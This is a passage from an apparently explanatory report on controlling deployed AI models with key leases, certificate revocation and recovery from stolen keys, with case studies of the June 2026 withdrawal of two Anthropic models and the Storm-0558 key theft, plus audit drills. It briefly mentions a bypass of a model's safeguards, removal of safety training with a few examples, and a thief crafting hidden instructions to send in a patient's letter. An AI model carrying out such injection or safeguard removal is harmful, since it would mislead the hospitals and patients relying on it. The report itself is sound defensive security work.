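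If silence counts as refusal, any two governments can stop the chips by doing nothing, and so can an attacker who disrupts two offices. If silence counts as consent after two weeks, a government that wants to refuse must deliver its refusal in that time, and the others have a reason to block it. The remaining members could vote to declare a signatory absent, but they could then use that vote to remove its veto.

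Governments could make the problem less common by naming deputies in other countries and signing several months of policy in advance, as ICANN did during the pandemic. But with advance signatures, a government that changes its mind in the second month may have to wait until the sixth for its refusal to take effect.

The default when signatures are missing could also depend on the use. Hospitals could keep running existing models, while new training runs above a set size would have to wait. This needs something like FlexHEG, because Petrie's simpler blocks can't tell whether a chip is writing a referral letter or training a model. It still wouldn't solve the hardest case, in which a government deliberately withholds its signature and could hold up every large training run in the world without having to defend a refusal.

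## Withdrawing permission and recovering from a stolen key

Refusing is simpler when a single developer holds the keys. Suppose the developer learns that the French hospital has been selling access to the referral model, which its licence forbids. The developer wants to stop the 50 French machines without disturbing the other 100. It can refuse in several ways, and each stops something different:

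| What the developer does | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Releases no more keys to the French hospital | Any French machine that restarts | Machines that are already running |
| Lets key leases run out | Running machines, one by one | Nothing, if the software erases the weights on time |
| Revokes a certificate | Whatever depends on that certificate | Machines that haven't received the news |
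| Rejects old signatures | Loading any model signed with the rejected key | Models already in memory |

The first refusal can be slow to take effect, because a server may run for months without restarting.

To revoke a certificate, the developer signs a list of certificates that machines must no longer accept. If a machine that can't fetch the latest list keeps using the old one, an attacker can keep a revoked key in use by blocking the connection. If the machine stops working instead, a network fault shuts down the hospital's AI system. Certificates that expire after a few days avoid much of this problem, since the developer only has to stop issuing new ones. They suit the credentials that hospitals show the key broker, but not the model-signing key, because renewing its certificate would mean taking the root key out of its safe every few days.

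Suppose a thief copied the model-signing key in March and the developer found out in June. If the machines reject every signature made with that key, they also reject version 11, which the developer signed in January. They can't just accept signatures dated before March, because the thief can backdate a signature. The developer's public log is better evidence. The machines can accept version 11 because its hash was in the log in January, and reject anything signed with that key that entered the log after the theft.

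### What makes a lease binding

A key lease is permission to use a released key for a fixed time. The HSM can't enforce the time limit, because the key is already on the hospital's machine. The machine also doesn't need the key after start-up, because the serving program has already decrypted the model's weights.

A lease therefore works only if the attested software enforces it. When the lease ends, the serving program must stop answering requests and erase both the data key and the readable weights, including the copy in the GPUs' memory. The developer builds these steps into the software image it approves, and attestation shows that the machine started that image. If the program erases the key but not the weights, the model keeps running after the lease ends.

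The program also needs a clock that the hospital can't change, because an administrator can set a server's ordinary clock back by a day, or pause the virtual machine and resume it later. The program should take the time from the broker's signed reply at each renewal, then count forward with a protected timer in the processor. But a hospital that has extracted the weights by attacking the hardware can ignore the lease.

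### How long a lease should last

A short lease makes withdrawal faster but makes the hospitals more dependent on the broker. Suppose the 150 machines renew only when their leases expire, and the renewals are spread evenly over time. With a lease of *L* hours, the broker handles 150 × 24/*L* renewals a day. A broker outage of *D* hours stops 150 × *D*/*L* machines, up to all 150.

| Lease | Last machine stops after a refusal | Renewals a day | Machines lost in a one-hour outage |
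|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Within 24 hours | 150 | About 6 |
| 6 hours | Within 6 hours | 600 | 25 |
| 1 hour | Within 1 hour | 3,600 | All 150 |

With a one-hour lease, any hour-long fault at the broker shuts down all three hospitals' systems, because a machine can't distinguish a refusal from a broken connection. The extra work is manageable, since even 3,600 renewals a day is only one every 24 seconds.

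An attacker could cause that fault deliberately, since anyone who can keep the broker offline for an hour can stop every machine on a one-hour lease. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* warns of a similar danger with tamper alarms that erase a device's keys, because someone who can trigger the alarm may be able to shut down a heart monitor at a critical moment.

Renewing early keeps machines running through short outages. If they renew halfway through a 24-hour lease, each always has at least 12 hours left, so a one-hour outage stops none of them. The broker then handles 300 renewals a day. After a refusal, the last machine still stops within 24 hours, but the average machine runs for 18 hours instead of 12.

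For the referral model, a 24-hour lease with early renewal seems reasonable, because a day of forbidden use would do limited harm and a shutdown would delay patients' care. A model that could help someone build a weapon would justify a one-hour lease and a second broker, even if some working time were lost.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A developer that runs a model on its own servers doesn't need a lease, because it can stop answering requests. The clearest example is the US order of June 2026, which took two of Anthropic's models out of use for 19 days.

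Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is informed" letter, which imposes an export licence requirement on one company immediately. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, even an employee in the United States, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The government acted after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same software flaws.

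The afternoon and evening of 12 June went roughly as follows, in US Eastern Time:

- **1:00 pm:** The government told Anthropic by phone to take both models down within 90 minutes, according to a company source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).
- **5:21 pm:** The letter arrived, by the account in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).
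- **9:26 pm:** Amazon posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces it.
- **9:57 pm:** Fable 5 answered a test request from the programmer Simon Willison, who was running a script that tried the model about once a minute.
- **9:59 pm:** The next request failed. The error message that Willison (2026) published said the model was not available and suggested an older one.

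Anthropic switched off access on its own service and asked Amazon to do the same on Amazon's cloud, but the models' weights stayed where they were. The government could not switch off access itself and relied on a legal order. None of these accounts mentions cryptographic keys, and an ordinary change to the servers' settings would explain the error message.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the practical effect a "global kill switch". It worked because users had access only to the running models. People in other countries can use the models' capabilities while the weights stay in the United States (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*).

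The letter concerned only foreign nationals, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. A permission system can refuse a group only if it can identify that group. The developer in the running example can stop the French hospital alone because it gave each hospital its own wrapping key and credentials, but it couldn't stop only the doctors who aren't French citizens.

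On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

If the order had covered the referral model and the developer had refused renewals as soon as the letter came, a one-hour lease would have stopped the last hospital machine by 6:21 pm, more than three and a half hours before Willison lost access. A 24-hour lease would have let some machines run until 5:21 pm the next day. Hosted access can stop faster than under either lease, but only after somebody decides to stop it.

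The hospitals couldn't count on a court to help in time, because even a strong legal case is likely to take longer than a lease lasts. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treating remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, and that one of Anthropic's customers sued to cancel the order.

### When a thief has the key

Refusing to use a key doesn't stop a thief who has a copy. In 2023, Microsoft found that a hacking group known as Storm-0558 was using one of its signing keys. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board links the group to China in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The hackers read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

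The key signed login tokens, which are short digital statements that a user has logged in. Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023) explains that a mail server accepts any token whose signature matches the published public key. The thieves could therefore use the private key to create a token for any user without a password.

Two mistakes made the theft much worse. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced these keys by hand, but after that process contributed to a major outage in 2021, the company stopped replacing them. No alarm warned staff about old keys, so this one still worked after seven years. The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the mail system's developers assumed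 a software library checked which accounts a key could sign for. The library checked only that the signature was valid, so a consumer key opened government mailboxes.

#### Detecting the theft

The State Department, a Microsoft customer, found the intrusion before Microsoft did. The department had written its own alert, called "Big Yellow Taxi", which compared the programs opening its mailboxes with the usual pattern. The alert went off on 16 June 2023. It needed a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a more expensive licence. It had given false alarms before, but the department investigated anyway.

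Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and took ten days to work out that someone was forging tokens. The forged tokens had valid signatures, so checking the signatures again would not have exposed them. The board describes a better method at Google, which records tokens when it issues them wherever possible, and can then spot a forged token because it has no matching record.

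The developer in the running example needs a similar record. Comparing the HSM's log with the list of releases, as suggested earlier, catches an insider who misuses the HSM, but not a thief who copies the key and signs on another computer, because the log doesn't record those signatures. The hospital machines should therefore report the hash of every model they load, and the developer should investigate any hash that doesn't match a model it released.

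#### Stopping and replacing the key

The next step is to make every machine reject the stolen key, even before a replacement is ready. Microsoft (2023) reports that it blocked forged tokens in its web mail service, replaced the key, and blocked the key's tokens for affected consumer customers. It also had to clear stored login data in other systems, because those systems could otherwise have kept accepting credentials derived from the key.

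The dates of these steps are less clear. In the board's timeline, Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, but elsewhere in the board's report, the company discovered the key's role only on 26 June. Waldman, in *Microsoft still investigating stolen MSA key from email attacks*, gives 29 June as the date Microsoft finished replacing the key.

Microsoft revoked all the consumer signing keys that had been active, not just the stolen one, and issued new ones from better-protected systems. That was sensible because Microsoft didn't know how the thieves had got in. Likewise, if the developer can't explain the theft of its model-signing key, it should also replace the policy-signing key, which sits in the same HSM. It should generate both replacements on a different HSM.

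#### Signing again

Microsoft had little to sign again, because users get new tokens when they log in. The developer, however, has to re-sign every model version that the hospitals still use. Before signing each one, it should compare the model's hash with a record from before the theft, such as the log or the witnesses' copies. A valid old signature isn't enough, because the thief may have made it.

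The hospitals may need to restart machines while this goes on. As a stopgap, the root key's holders can sign a short list of hashes of genuine versions, and the machines can load only those versions. The rollback counter described earlier still blocks versions that the developer has withdrawn.

#### Finding out what the thief did

Revoking the key made the investigation easier. Microsoft's systems no longer signed anything with it, so every new signature had to come from the thieves. Their continued attempts to use the revoked key helped Microsoft find the accounts they were targeting. They then went back to phishing.

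Missing logs made it harder to tell when the intrusion began. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that thieves had entered the department's mailboxes on 21 June, but logs later showed access on 6 June. The department hadn't bought the premium licence it needed to examine the earlier period itself. Microsoft normally kept logs for only 30 days, so the board says the whole campaign may have begun before the published date of 15 May.

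Nobody has publicly established how or when the thieves got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 theories. In September 2023 it said the key had most probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. In March 2024 it corrected this, because it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It no longer had the logs that might have settled the question. A developer should keep the records of a key until some years after the last machine stops accepting it.

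The Binance theft of October 2026 shows why recovery depends on the cause. Binance thinks the attackers misused its signing service, while outside analysts think they had a copy of a wallet key. New keys alone wouldn't stop attackers who can still get the service to sign for them, and repairing the service wouldn't stop attackers who can sign with their own copy of the key. Until a company knows which happened, it has to replace its keys and repair the service.

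Less can be repaired after the theft of a decryption key than of a signing key. Machines can reject a bad signature, but a thief can decrypt a file at home without any other machine's approval, and no log records it. If someone steals the French hospital's wrapping key, the wrapped data key and the encrypted 400 GB file, they can read version 11. A new data key protects only version 12 and later.

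### Weights that nobody can call back

Revocation can't disable a readable copy of the weights, whether a thief made it or the developer published it. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that people can run downloaded models without continuing to depend on a provider, and that free tools now run compressed versions on ordinary computers. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the order three days later could have stopped Anthropic from serving the model, but it couldn't have disabled the copies people had already downloaded.

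The developer of an open model can't force anyone to install a safer version. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. The model was hosted by OpenAI, so customers may also be able to remove the safety training from hosted models they are allowed to train. But OpenAI could close a misused account, while the developer of an open model can't cut off access to a copy on a private computer.

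Withdrawal can also push people towards models with less oversight. Gomes argues that this happens when governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative. The French hospital, for instance, could download an open model as soon as its leases end and use it without a usage log. Gomes would instead put controls into the chips, an approach that has the limits described in the previous section.

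A leak also affects legitimate users of the model. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* points out that a thief can study a stolen copy to find inputs that mislead it, then use them against other devices running the same model. Someone with the referral model's weights could test thousands of hidden instructions in private and send the most effective one to the German hospital in a patient's letter. The developer may have to retrain the model as well as change the keys.

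To learn who leaked a copy, the developer can hide a different pattern, called a fingerprint, in the weights of each hospital's version. The fingerprint has to survive further training, compression, and a thief who compares two hospitals' copies to find where they differ.

### Drills for an auditor

An auditor should run these drills on test machines first, with dummy weights and test keys, and warn the hospitals before testing any system that patients depend on.

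| Drill | Result it should give | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse renewal to one machine and send it a request every minute | It stops answering by the end of its lease and can't get the key after a restart | The program ignores the lease, or a second copy of the key exists |
| Disconnect a machine just after renewal and set its clock back a day | It stops at the same time as it would have otherwise | The program trusts the hospital's clock |
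| Load dummy weights containing a known pattern, let the lease end, then search CPU and GPU memory in debug mode | The pattern is gone | The program stops answering but leaves the weights in memory |
| Withdraw permission from one hospital | Its 50 machines stop and the other 100 carry on | The hospitals share a credential or a key |
| Switch off the broker for an hour, with 24-hour leases renewed only at expiry | About 6 of 150 machines stop, then recover without help | Many renewals fall at the same hour, perhaps because staff restarted all the machines together |
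| Revoke a test signing key while one machine is switched off, then start that machine | It fetches the new list and rejects the key | Machines that miss an announcement keep trusting stolen keys |
| Sign a harmless model with a copied test key, outside the HSM, and load it | The developer gets an alert within an hour | Nobody compares what the machines load with what the developer issued |
| Ask for the age of every active key | None is past its retirement date, and an alarm would have warned staff | The developer has repeated Microsoft's mistake |
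| Ask what one key has signed or unwrapped since its creation | A complete list, with a reason for each entry | After a theft, nobody could say what the thief had touched |
| Declare the model-signing key stolen, without warning the holders | Three holders certify a new key and every machine rejects the old one within the agreed time | Holders can't be reached, or the procedure exists only on paper |

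The auditor should time the last drill from the announcement until all 150 machines reject the old key, not just until the holders sign a new certificate.
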